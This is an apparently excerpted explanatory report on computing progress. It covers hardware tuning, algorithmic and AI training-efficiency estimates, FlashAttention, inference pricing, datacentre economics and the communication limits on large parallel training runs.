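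Each vector instruction here handles four numbers at once. The compiler can insert some of them itself. A programmer who knows the processor can choose better ones by hand, but the code may then need rewriting for a different processor.

The final version reaches 42% of peak, so even a program running at peak would be only 2.4 times as fast. Intel's professionally tuned library performs similarly, taking 0.41 seconds on the first call and about 0.30 seconds, or 55% of peak, on later ones, according to *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023). On a newer machine with 48 cores, Schardl's hand-tuned code reached 58%.

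The 2020 paper reports a larger total gain, 62,806-fold, mainly because its Python program was slower. That program took about seven hours, and the final version took 0.41 seconds, slightly longer than in the lectures. The steps in between also differ. The C program was 47 times as fast as Python in the paper, according to Mytton's *Paper notes*, but 18 times as fast in the lectures. Different compiler settings or loop orders could explain the difference in the C results.

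Both totals exaggerate what typical programs could gain, because people who need to multiply large matrices quickly usually call a library instead of using plain Python loops. In PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), an independent test on smaller matrices and an old two-core computer, the NumPy library was about 2,992 times as fast as plain Python. Python programmers can use NumPy with one line of code. Matrix multiplication is also unusually easy to divide among cores, and Schardl warns that most programs take far more ingenuity to parallelise.

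### How fast algorithms improve

Tuning makes a processor carry out a method faster, whereas a better algorithm reduces the number of steps. The saving usually grows with the size of the problem. A simple way to sort a list compares nearly every pair of items, which takes roughly n² steps for n items, while better methods take about n log₂ n. That is about 100 times fewer steps for 1,000 items and about 50,000 times fewer for a million.

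*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) measures algorithmic progress across computer science. Sherry and Thompson took 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks, where each family is a set of methods for the same problem, and traced their history through more than 1,137 research papers. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem. For each family, they converted the total improvement since the first algorithm into an annual rate and compared it with the average annual growth in processor speed on the SPECint benchmark from 1978 to 2017.

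| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 6% | 18% |
| One million | 15% | 30% |
| One billion | 28% | 43% |

Improvement rates varied enormously around these medians. About half of the families improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. The fastest rates come from problems whose first algorithm took exponential time, meaning that each extra item multiplied the work. One example is finding the best arrangement of a search tree. In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced the work from exponential time to about n³ steps for n items, and other researchers reached n log n in the same year. No exact method has improved on that growth rate since.

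This example also shows why past rates are a poor guide to future gains. Anyone who uses a modern library already has most of these improvements. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the families then known, but the share fell in later decades. According to later work by Liu and colleagues, about half of the problems already have algorithms with the best growth rate theoretically possible.

The study also gives every family the same weight, however often people use it. Mytton asks how many published algorithms ever reach the programs that most developers write. For example, the matrix multiplication methods that followed a 1990 algorithm by Coppersmith and Winograd need fewer steps for extremely large matrices, but their overhead is so large that Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation. Such large overhead seems to be an exception, because it had not grown systematically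 in the 65% of families where they could count the actual steps.

### When an approximate answer is enough

When an exact algorithm can't get much faster, a program may save time by accepting some error. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a set of stops. Finding the exact solution to one case with 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. An approximate method that guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one can handle 100,000 stops in minutes.

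*The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) tests how common such savings are. Li and colleagues collected 332 approximation algorithms and compared the best of them with the best exact algorithms for 118 problems, nearly the same set that Sherry and Thompson used. They made the comparison for three problem sizes and several levels of permitted error.

Only about a fifth of the problems had gained a substantially better growth rate. The annual speedup since each problem's first algorithm was negligible for 85 to 90% of problems, whatever their size or the permitted error. Most of the rest gained enormously. Between a quarter and a third of the problems believed to need exponential time have an approximate method that avoids it. Approximation also raised the share of problems solvable in linear time from 35% to 43%. In linear time, doubling the data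 only doubles the work, so this gain matters most for very large datasets.

The survey may miss some useful shortcuts, because it includes only algorithms with a proven limit on their error. Programmers often use methods that work well in practice without such a proof, including neural networks. A network of fixed size does a fixed amount of calculation, so it can only approximate the answer to a problem whose exact solution needs more. Li and colleagues argue that if few textbook problems have good approximations with guarantees, many functions that networks learn will lack guarantees too. This is a reason to doubt that AI can reliably replace exact algorithms everywhere, though a network that sometimes fails on the worst case can still be useful if it handles the typical case well.

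### FlashAttention

Matrix multiplication, the main calculation in AI, has little of the room for speedup found in ordinary programs. NVIDIA's *cuBLAS Strided Batched Matrix Multiply* calls it possibly the most optimised routine in scientific computing, with versions written by experts for every type of processor. The larger recent gains have come from the steps around it, especially attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to the others.

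For a text of n tokens, attention calculates an n-by-n table of scores. It converts each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, then uses the weights to average a second table, which holds a row of values for each token. A straightforward program writes the scores to the GPU's main memory, reads them back to calculate the weights, then writes the weights and reads those back too. For 16,384 tokens in FP16, the table of scores takes up 537 megabytes for every attention head in every layer, while the table of values, with a typical 128 numbers per token, takes up only 4 megabytes. The program therefore spends most of its time moving scores and weights to and from main memory.

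The fix is to work on blocks small enough for the chip's SRAM, as the divide-and-conquer program did with its cache. The difficulty is that each weight depends on the whole row:

weight of token i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n)),

where s_i is the score of token i. FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, gets around this by keeping two running totals for each row, one of the exponentials and one of the values multiplied by them. It divides the second by the first only after the last block. To stop the exponentials from becoming too large to store, it subtracts the highest score so far, m, from every score. When a later block contains a higher score, m′, it multiplies both totals by e^(m − m′) and carries on. The result is the same as before apart from rounding, and the full table of scores never has to go to main memory.

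In one test by Dao and colleagues on an Nvidia A100, the new version cut memory traffic from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. It did 13% more arithmetic because it recalculates scores during training instead of storing them. Extra arithmetic is worth doing to avoid memory traffic when the chip's arithmetic units would otherwise be idle.

Programmers have had to rewrite FlashAttention for new chips. The second version reached up to 73% of peak speed on the A100 but only about 35% on the H100. A third version, from 2024, raised the H100 figure to 75%, and a fourth reached 71% on the B200 in 2026. Much of this work recovers the share of peak speed that the previous version lost on newer hardware, so the rewrites don't each add another factor of two.

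### How much of their peak AI systems reach

A whole training run reaches a smaller share of the chips' peak speed than its best routines do, because chips also wait for memory and for results from other chips. Engineers call this share utilisation, and calculate it by dividing the number of operations the model needs by the number the chips could have done at peak speed in the same time.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported in 2025 that it had trained its V3 model on Nvidia H800 chips at about 39% of their peak 16-bit speed. In 2026, Nvidia reported training a model of the same design on its GB200 system at about 1.05 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, or 42% of the peak 16-bit speed. But both used 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic, and the chips' peak 8-bit speed is twice as high, so they reached only about 20% of that peak.

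Writing text uses a much smaller share. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that a server with eight H800s wrote about 14,800 tokens per second across all its users. Its model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so this comes to 1.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Exstill's measurements of a small language model on a B300 are much lower.

| Work | Year | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
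| Attention only, B200 | 2026 | 71% | – |
| Training DeepSeek-V3, H800 | 2025 | 39% | 19% |
| Training the same design, GB200 | 2026 | 42% | 21% |
| DeepSeek writing text for many users, H800 | 2025 | – | 7% |
| Small model writing for 16 users, B300 | 2026 | – | 0.4% |
| Small model writing for one user, B300 | 2026 | – | 0.07% |

*The shares for writing text follow by arithmetic. DeepSeek's figure leaves out attention, which could double it.*

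If an entire training run could reach 70% of peak, about what the best attention routines reach, it would run 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's example by the 16-bit measure. By the 8-bit measure it would run 3.3 times as fast, but only if nearly all the arithmetic could use 8 bits. At their long-run rate of improvement, Nvidia's chips take 1 to 2.5 years to provide the same gains. Real training runs will probably gain less from tuning, because thousands of chips have to spend some time waiting for each other's results. Methods that lower the compute a model needs could save more, but they change the model or its training instead of running the same calculation faster.

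Memory bandwidth sets the limit when a large model serves few users, so the low figures for writing text don't mean that better code could make it hundreds of times faster. Small models leave more room for improvement, but even there Exstill's estimate of the savings from careful tuning amounts to only about a twofold gain for the GPU.

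## How fast do better AI methods reduce the compute required?

By most estimates, the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls 3- to 20-fold each year, far faster than chips improve. These figures are very uncertain, and much of the gain probably comes from better training data. Some of the gain appears only in very large training runs, so better methods can't fully replace growth in computing power.

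### Measuring the gain

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. For each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers average this over a large body of text. A model that gives the right token a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3 on it. The average never reaches zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. As training compute C grows, the loss falls towards a floor along a curve called a scaling law:

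loss = floor + A × C^(−α).

To compare two methods, researchers train models of several sizes with each, fit A and α, and calculate how much compute each method needs to reach the same loss. The ratio of these two amounts is the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Forecasters multiply physical compute by this gain to get effective compute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent design that was common in language models before it. They put the floor at 1.9. Their fits give A = 86.2 and α = 0.093 for the transformer, and A = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM. To reach a loss of 5.3, which is 3.4 above the floor, the transformer needs

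C = (86.2 / 3.4)^(1/0.093) ≈ 1.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

The same calculation for the LSTM gives 8.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or 6.8 times as much.

| Target loss | Transformer (FLOP) | LSTM (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 1.25 × 10¹⁵ | 8.5 × 10¹⁵ | 6.8× |
| 4.4 | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | 25× |

*Calculated from rounded values of α. With exact values, Gundlach and colleagues get 7.9× and 29×.*

The gain nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, so no single number can describe how much better the transformer is. If both methods had the same α, the gain would be the same at every loss.

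The estimated rate can depend enormously on the accuracy target. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the compute needed to label 60% of test images correctly halves every 7.7 months, a threefold fall per year. The compute needed for 88% halves every 0.67 months, a 250,000-fold fall per year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that early models might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, so better methods get nearly all the credit for reaching it. A well-known older estimate of a 44-fold fall from 2012 to 2019 used an easy target, the accuracy of the 2012 model AlexNet.

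### Estimates for language models

Rerunning old methods at today's scale would be expensive, so most researchers infer the rate from already published models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) covers hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. It uses a scaling law in which a model's effective size and effective training data grow exponentially with its year of publication, and the best-fitting growth rates give the rate of progress. By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year, halving every eight months.

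That calculation assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower.

Losses are hard to compare between models with different training data. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. They assumed that

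capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where b stands for the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share the same methods and data. On average, k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which has the same effect on capability as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

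This result depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. Estimating k from Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold gain per year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold gain. Ho and colleagues found no clear reason for the difference and trusted the Llama 3.1 figure less.

The highest estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each of several scores on a benchmark index, the paper takes the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fits a line through them. The compute needed to reach a given score falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

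These figures measure catch-up, meaning how quickly others can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Frontier progress is how much further the best developers can get with the same compute. Catch-up can be faster because followers know the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's output.

The individual lines in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* range from a twofold to a 30,000-fold fall in required compute per year. A critic suspected that the result depended on two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Leaving them out lowered the weighted average to 44-fold but didn't change the median. A pair of models from the Chinese company Alibaba also fits a high rate. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold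 fall per year.

Controlled experiments give a much lower figure. Patel and Han trained small models from scratch using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 (*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, September 2026). The compute needed to reach a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 1.57 a year.

| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
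| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× | Small experiments, 2019–2025 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 1.5–64× | Initial training, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1–50× | Most capable models, without distilled ones |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× | All training, an informal best guess |
| MIRI | 16–60× | 2–200× | Catching up, 2023–2025 |

*The ranges aren't equivalent. The first is one standard deviation, Epoch AI's is an 80% interval, and MIRI's is an 80% interval around the author's overall expectation of 20×.*

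### Data, distillation and reinforcement learning

The estimates differ partly because they are based on different definitions of better methods. Epoch AI illustrates the problem by comparing GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart. At a tenfold gain per year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet both are transformers and their designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

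Better training data may explain much of the reduction in compute. Early models learned from largely unsorted web pages, while developers now filter their text heavily, choose the mix of subjects and use other models to write additional examples. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data was the main source of progress, and that apart from improving data, developers mostly scaled up from 2022 to 2024. He also sees signs that new model designs and training algorithms have begun to contribute more.

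Patel and Han tested this by combining each year's methods with each year's datasets. At their largest scale, 10¹⁹ FLOP, moving from the 2019 to the 2025 dataset cut the compute required by a factor of up to 12, while moving to the 2025 methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains overlap. Multiplied together, they would give a 44-fold reduction, but a rate of 1.57-fold a year gives only about 15-fold over six years.

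Data quality may matter less for large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one needs so much text that strict filtering would mean training it on the same pages many times. The datasets in the experiment were also mostly different selections from one public archive of web pages, and developers can't keep improving their data by selecting from a fixed archive. Patel and Han didn't test whether text written by models can replace new human text.

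**Distillation** means training a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT itself, so it overstates the efficiency gain when read as a 33-fold improvement. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability but doesn't help the leading developer surpass it. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded models known to be distilled, whereas MIRI kept them, which makes sense for measuring catch-up. Developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation, so neither group could fully separate distilled models from the rest.

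**Reinforcement learning** comes after the initial training on text. The model attempts problems such as mathematical proofs or programming tasks, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers use it to produce reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models improved on science and mathematics tests by the same amount as if their initial training had used ten times the compute. Some of that gain comes from the extra compute used at inference to generate longer answers. The MIRI analysis uses reasoning models' scores at their highest effort and generally counts only the compute for initial training, so it overstates their efficiency. Companies publish too little about their reinforcement learning for anyone to estimate a reliable yearly rate of improvement.

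### Gains that grow with scale

The threefold yearly rate corresponds to a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace this total to particular inventions. They began with ablations, experiments that replace one component of a model with an older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. Their test model was a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters.

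| Improvement | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| Adjusting the size of training steps separately for each parameter (AdamW) | 1.67× |
| Encoding the position of each token as a rotation | 1.44× |
| A newer function between layers (SwiGLU) | 1.17× |
| A simpler way of rescaling (RMSNorm) | 1.09× |
| Changing how the step size shrinks during training | below 1.05× |

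These modest savings don't multiply when the changes are combined. Four changes that should together have cut compute by a factor of 3.55 cut it by a factor of only 1.33. Going from an LSTM to a modern transformer cut it by a factor of 7.9, against 21.7 predicted from the separate steps. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a finished design suit one another, so putting back one old part does more damage than putting back all of them.

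They then added estimates from other studies. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, reduce the compute required by a factor of about 2. Better data reduces it by a factor of about 3, and better ways of dividing text into tokens by about 1.6. These estimates brought the total reduction to 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

To find the rest, they trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. Undoing four of the main design changes since 2017 lowered the transformer's α only from 0.093 to 0.089, so those changes help by about the same factor at any scale. The LSTM's α was much lower, at 0.067, so the transformer's lead over it keeps growing with compute, as in the worked example.

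Changing how developers divide compute between parameters and data also matters more at large scale. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 advice implied that a developer with ten times the compute should use 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, about 3.2-fold each, a rule named Chinchilla after their model. The two rules give similar results at around 10²⁰ FLOP, but in larger runs the older one produces models too big for the amount of text they are trained on.

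Gundlach and colleagues extended all these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023.

| Source of gain | Saving in compute | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla rule for parameters and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Other changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

That leaves only a 6.5-fold gap to the estimate of 22,000. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, however, the total saving would be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law.

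If this is right, growth in compute has produced part of what researchers measure as algorithmic progress. Suppose that nobody invents anything new, and developers train the same modern design with 4.1 times as much compute each year, which is the historical growth rate. Their algorithmic efficiency would rise by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. The 63% annual gain would stop if compute stopped growing.

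Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the size of this effect, using figures from an earlier version of the paper. With compute growing as it actually did from 2017 to 2025, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months. If compute had stayed fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have doubled every 13 months, and nearly all of that slower progress would have come from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

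### How strong the evidence is

The figure of 3,360 relies on a long extrapolation. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM experiments stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, about 100,000 times less than the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues draw their conclusion. Even the LSTM's 8.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in the worked example is beyond the tested range. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two values of α by 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves fixed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The switch to transformers and the Chinchilla rule still accounted for most of the total, so the claim that large-scale gains dominate is more robust than any single total.

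The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. If imperfect settings harm the performance of large LSTMs more than that of small ones, careful tuning would narrow the gap in α. An earlier study of speech models also found a steeper curve for transformers, but earlier studies of other tasks found that a model's design hardly changes the slope.

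Forethought makes the opposite criticism, that the paper understates the role of scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold saving, but later research suggests that the saving grows with compute. Its size is still unclear, as estimates are 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one study and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in another. Reinforcement learning may also depend on scale, because a model has to solve some problems before training can reinforce its successes. Nobody has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute.

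Better data is the main reason to expect progress even without more compute. Epoch AI notes that models improved over a recent year in which training compute hardly grew, which methods that work better at scale can't easily explain. It also compares GPT-3, from 2020, with OpenAI's later gpt-oss-20b, which used about the same training compute and does far better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI puts the gain at 2- to 5-fold a year. Both models are transformers, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain the gain, although gpt-oss-20b may owe part of its performance to distillation from a larger model.

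A slowdown in compute growth would therefore probably slow algorithmic progress but not stop it. Developers with small budgets will probably also gain less from new methods than the headline rates suggest, unless they can distil someone else's model.

### The price of using a model

A model that takes less compute to train can still cost more to use. Qwen3-30B-A3B needed a tenth of its predecessor's training compute, but it costs more to run on the same tests because its price per token is similar and it generates many more tokens per answer.

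Prices per token therefore overstate how quickly a fixed capability gets cheaper. In the MIRI analysis, the price per token at a given benchmark score fell by a median of 37-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) instead compared the cost of running an entire benchmark, which includes the cost of the longer answers. By this measure, the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

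Better methods, cheaper chips and competition between suppliers all contributed to that fall. To isolate the effect of better methods, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models. Any company can offer to run these, so they sell for little more than they cost to run. After subtracting the fall in hardware prices, they attributed about a threefold gain per year to better algorithms.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this price figure beside two similar ones, the eight-month halving time for training compute and a guess of about 4-fold a year by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. The agreement supports the figure less than it seems to, because the price figure concerns inference while the halving time concerns training, and a technique can improve one without the other. For example, a developer can use extra compute to train a small model for longer, to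 get a model that is cheaper to run.

It is unclear from more recent prices whether the decline has continued. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), Zhu multiplies each model's price per token by the number of tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests, and adjusts for quality. From April 2025 to July 2026, this index rises by 0.31 a year, but the interval runs from a fall of 0.61 to a rise of 1.45. The token counts all date from July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to earlier months. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models on the study's cost frontier.

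Users of the most capable models have not seen their bills fall at these rates. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running frontier models on the benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and generated longer reasoning.

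## What can large remote datacentres substitute for?

A large datacentre can make up for slower progress in chips by sharing chips among users and by running many chips on one job. Sharing lets people with weak or rarely used machines rent strong ones, and it lowers costs because expensive chips are idle less often. These savings soon reach a limit, since they come only from reducing idle time. Running many chips together has contributed far more. It makes larger AI models possible, but doesn't reduce the cost or energy of each operation. Electricity will probably be the first limit on the size of a single site.

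### Sharing expensive chips

The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples takes up 70 gigabytes in FP8, several times the memory of most phones. A phone can instead send a question of a few hundred bytes to a datacentre, where a B200 holds the model and serves many people at once.

The saving comes from costs that an owner pays whether or not the chip is in use. Suppose an accelerator costs $12,000 a year, including electricity, staff and a share of the purchase price.

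| Share of the year in use | Useful hours | Cost per useful hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 438 | $27.40 |
| 10% | 876 | $13.70 |
| 50% | 4,380 | $2.74 |
| 90% | 7,884 | $1.52 |

A firm that uses its own chip 10% of the time pays five times as much per useful hour as firms that share a chip and keep it busy half the time. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) cites a rental price of about $3.50 an hour for an H100 in September 2024. At that price, renting is cheaper than buying for anyone who needs the chip less than 39% of the time.

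Mytton puts utilisation at around 50% in the best very large cloud datacentres and far lower in most other systems. Moving work from a mostly idle company server to such a datacentre can therefore get several times as much computing from each server, but raising utilisation further could at most double that. These figures measure how much of the time servers are busy, and a busy chip may still run at a small fraction of its peak speed.

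Renting also lets customers finish sooner. Renting a thousand chips for one hour costs the same as renting one chip for a thousand hours (about six weeks). This helps only if the job can be divided well among the chips, because Amdahl's law still limits the speedup.

### Delay, privacy and dependence

Signals in optical fibre take about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so a round trip to a datacentre 3,000 kilometres away takes at least 30 milliseconds. Someone reading a chatbot's answer won't notice that delay. But a car at 108 kilometres an hour moves 0.9 metres in that time, and a mobile connection can also fail, so emergency braking has to run on a chip in the car.

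Privacy rules out remote computing for some other work. Encryption protects data on the way to the datacentre, but an ordinary processor must decrypt the data before using it. Some processors shield the decrypted data from the datacentre's operator, but the customer must then trust the chip's manufacturer. Methods for calculating directly on encrypted numbers are far too slow for large AI models.

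Customers also depend on a few suppliers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 68% for the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in the 2019 cloud market. In the paper's own data, the share of AI supercomputer performance owned by companies rose from 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, and about three-quarters of total performance was in the United States. A provider can raise its prices or turn a customer away, and a government can restrict access, as the US government has done with exports of AI chips. University researchers can rent AI supercomputers, but often can't afford more than a few thousand chips even for a short time.

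### More chips instead of better ones

Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. They estimated growth rates from the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started operating. The table compares these rates with the change from Summit, a US government machine that led in 2019, to Colossus, which the AI company xAI built in Memphis.

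| | Growth per year, leading systems | Summit, 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 | Colossus relative to Summit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (FLOP/s) | 2.5× | 3.5 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ | 57× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 28,000 | 200,000 | 7× |
| Power | 2.0× | 13 MW | 300 MW | 23× |
| Hardware cost (2025 dollars) | 1.9× | $200 million | $7 billion | 35× |
| Speed per watt | 1.34× | – | – | 2.5× |

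*The last column follows by division.*

About half of the yearly growth in speed came from more chips and half from faster chips, but the faster chips drew more power and cost more. On a logarithmic scale, roughly 70% of the growth came from using more electricity and 30% from using it more efficiently. Colossus is 57 times as fast as Summit, but only 1.6 times as fast per dollar of hardware.

The rate of 2.5× a year depends partly on the starting date. Summit was well above the trend line of its time, and from Summit to Colossus the speed of the leading machine grew about 1.9× a year. The data also cover only 10 to 20% of all AI supercomputer capacity, and Pilz and colleagues expect one in ten of their cost estimates to be wrong by more than a factor of three.

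Training compute for the largest models has grown faster than supercomputers, by 4 to 5× a year, partly because training runs last 1.4 times as long each year. Developers can't keep lengthening runs at this rate for long. If the trend continued, the largest runs would take 16 months by 2030, and a developer who waited for better chips and methods could finish sooner.

### Dividing one training run among many chips

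To train one model on thousands of chips, developers have to divide each training step among the chips, which then have to exchange results. There are four ways to divide the work, and developers usually combine them.

**Data parallelism** gives each group of chips a complete copy of the model and a different part of the batch. After every step, the groups average the adjustments they calculated. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that for this averaging, each copy has to receive about two numbers per parameter. For a model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each, that is 280 gigabytes per step. If each copy occupies four servers that can each receive 400 gigabytes per second, the exchange takes 0.18 seconds.

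**Tensor parallelism** splits individual matrix multiplications across chips. Each chip holds part of a layer's parameters and calculates part of every sum, so the chips have to combine their partial sums before starting the next layer. This takes so much communication that developers usually confine it to chips joined by very fast links, such as the eight in an H100 server.

**Pipeline parallelism** gives each chip different layers, like stations on an assembly line. A chip sends only one list of numbers per token to the next chip, but later stations have nothing to do until the first results arrive. Developers therefore cut the batch into m smaller pieces. With N stations, the idle share of the time in a simple schedule is

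idle share = (N − 1) / (N − 1 + m).

Each of eight stations is idle 88% of the time if the batch goes through whole, and 18% of the time if it is split into 32 pieces. Newer schedules fill nearly all this idle time with work that can be postponed.

**Expert parallelism** works only for mixture-of-experts models. It puts the experts, which are alternative parts of a layer, on different chips and sends each token's numbers to the chip that holds the expert chosen for that token.

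Each form of parallelism requires more communication as it expands, so it is usually best to expand several together. In a simplified case that considers only network traffic, a cluster with 16 times as many chips should use twice as much data parallelism, twice as much pipeline parallelism and four times as much tensor parallelism.

### The largest useful batch

Both data and pipeline parallelism cut up the batch, so they work better with large batches. But a larger batch only makes the estimate of the best adjustment less noisy, and at some point the estimate is accurate enough. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use an approximation that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

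improvement per step = maximum improvement / (1 + B/b),

where b is the batch size and B is the critical batch size, which depends on how noisy the estimates are. When b is a tenth of B, doubling the batch makes each step 1.8 times as useful, so training needs little more than half as many steps. When b equals B, doubling it makes each step only 1.33 times as useful, although the step takes twice the compute.

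The critical batch size grows as models improve, because the remaining errors are smaller and take more examples to detect. Nobody knows exactly how fast it grows. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows with the sixth root of training compute, so a thousandfold increase in compute would allow batches about 3 times as large. DeepSeek's 2024 measurements suggested roughly the cube root, which would allow batches 10 times as large. Bergsma and colleagues found in 2025 that it grows with about the square root of the amount of training data. If developers increase parameters and data equally, that implies the fourth root of compute, which would allow batches about 6 times as large.

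### When moving data becomes the limit

To find the largest practical training run, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated a model made of matrix multiplications, which make up most of a transformer's arithmetic. Their program searched the possible ways of dividing the work for the smallest cluster that could finish in three months. On standard H100 servers, efficiency fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once the training run reached about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is about 40 times the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run as of October 2025. If training compute keeps growing at 4.2× a year, developers will reach this level in early 2028.

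Beyond that level, extra chips still speed up training, but less efficiently. The absolute limit is delay, because some operations have to happen one after another:

- A model with 100 blocks, each with two matrix multiplications, needs at least 400 multiplications in sequence per step, 200 forwards through the model and 200 backwards.
- Each takes at least 9 microseconds, including the network delay, however many chips share the work. A step therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, and three months have room for 2.2 billion steps.
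- With 4 million tokens per batch, the model can see 8.7 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla rule, it can have 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
- Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so the largest possible run is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

The table shows how the efficient range changes with different assumptions.

| H100 cluster, ordinary (dense) model | Efficient up to (FLOP) |
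|---|---|
| Standard hardware | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Fast links within a server extended to the whole cluster | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Both hardware improvements | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Standard hardware, critical batch size growing as DeepSeek measured | 3 × 10³³ |

The batch assumption matters most because the limit grows with the square of the batch size. The 4 million tokens in the worked example already look low, since DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of up to 63 million. Batches of that size would raise the limit about 250-fold for an otherwise identical model. For models like V3, which uses only one eighteenth of its parameters for each token, the formula also divides the limit by 18, which leaves a 14-fold gain.

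Hardware has also improved since the study. Nvidia now joins 72 chips with fast links, up from eight. But the simulation assumes that chips never fail. Money may run out first anyway, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

### Training across several sites

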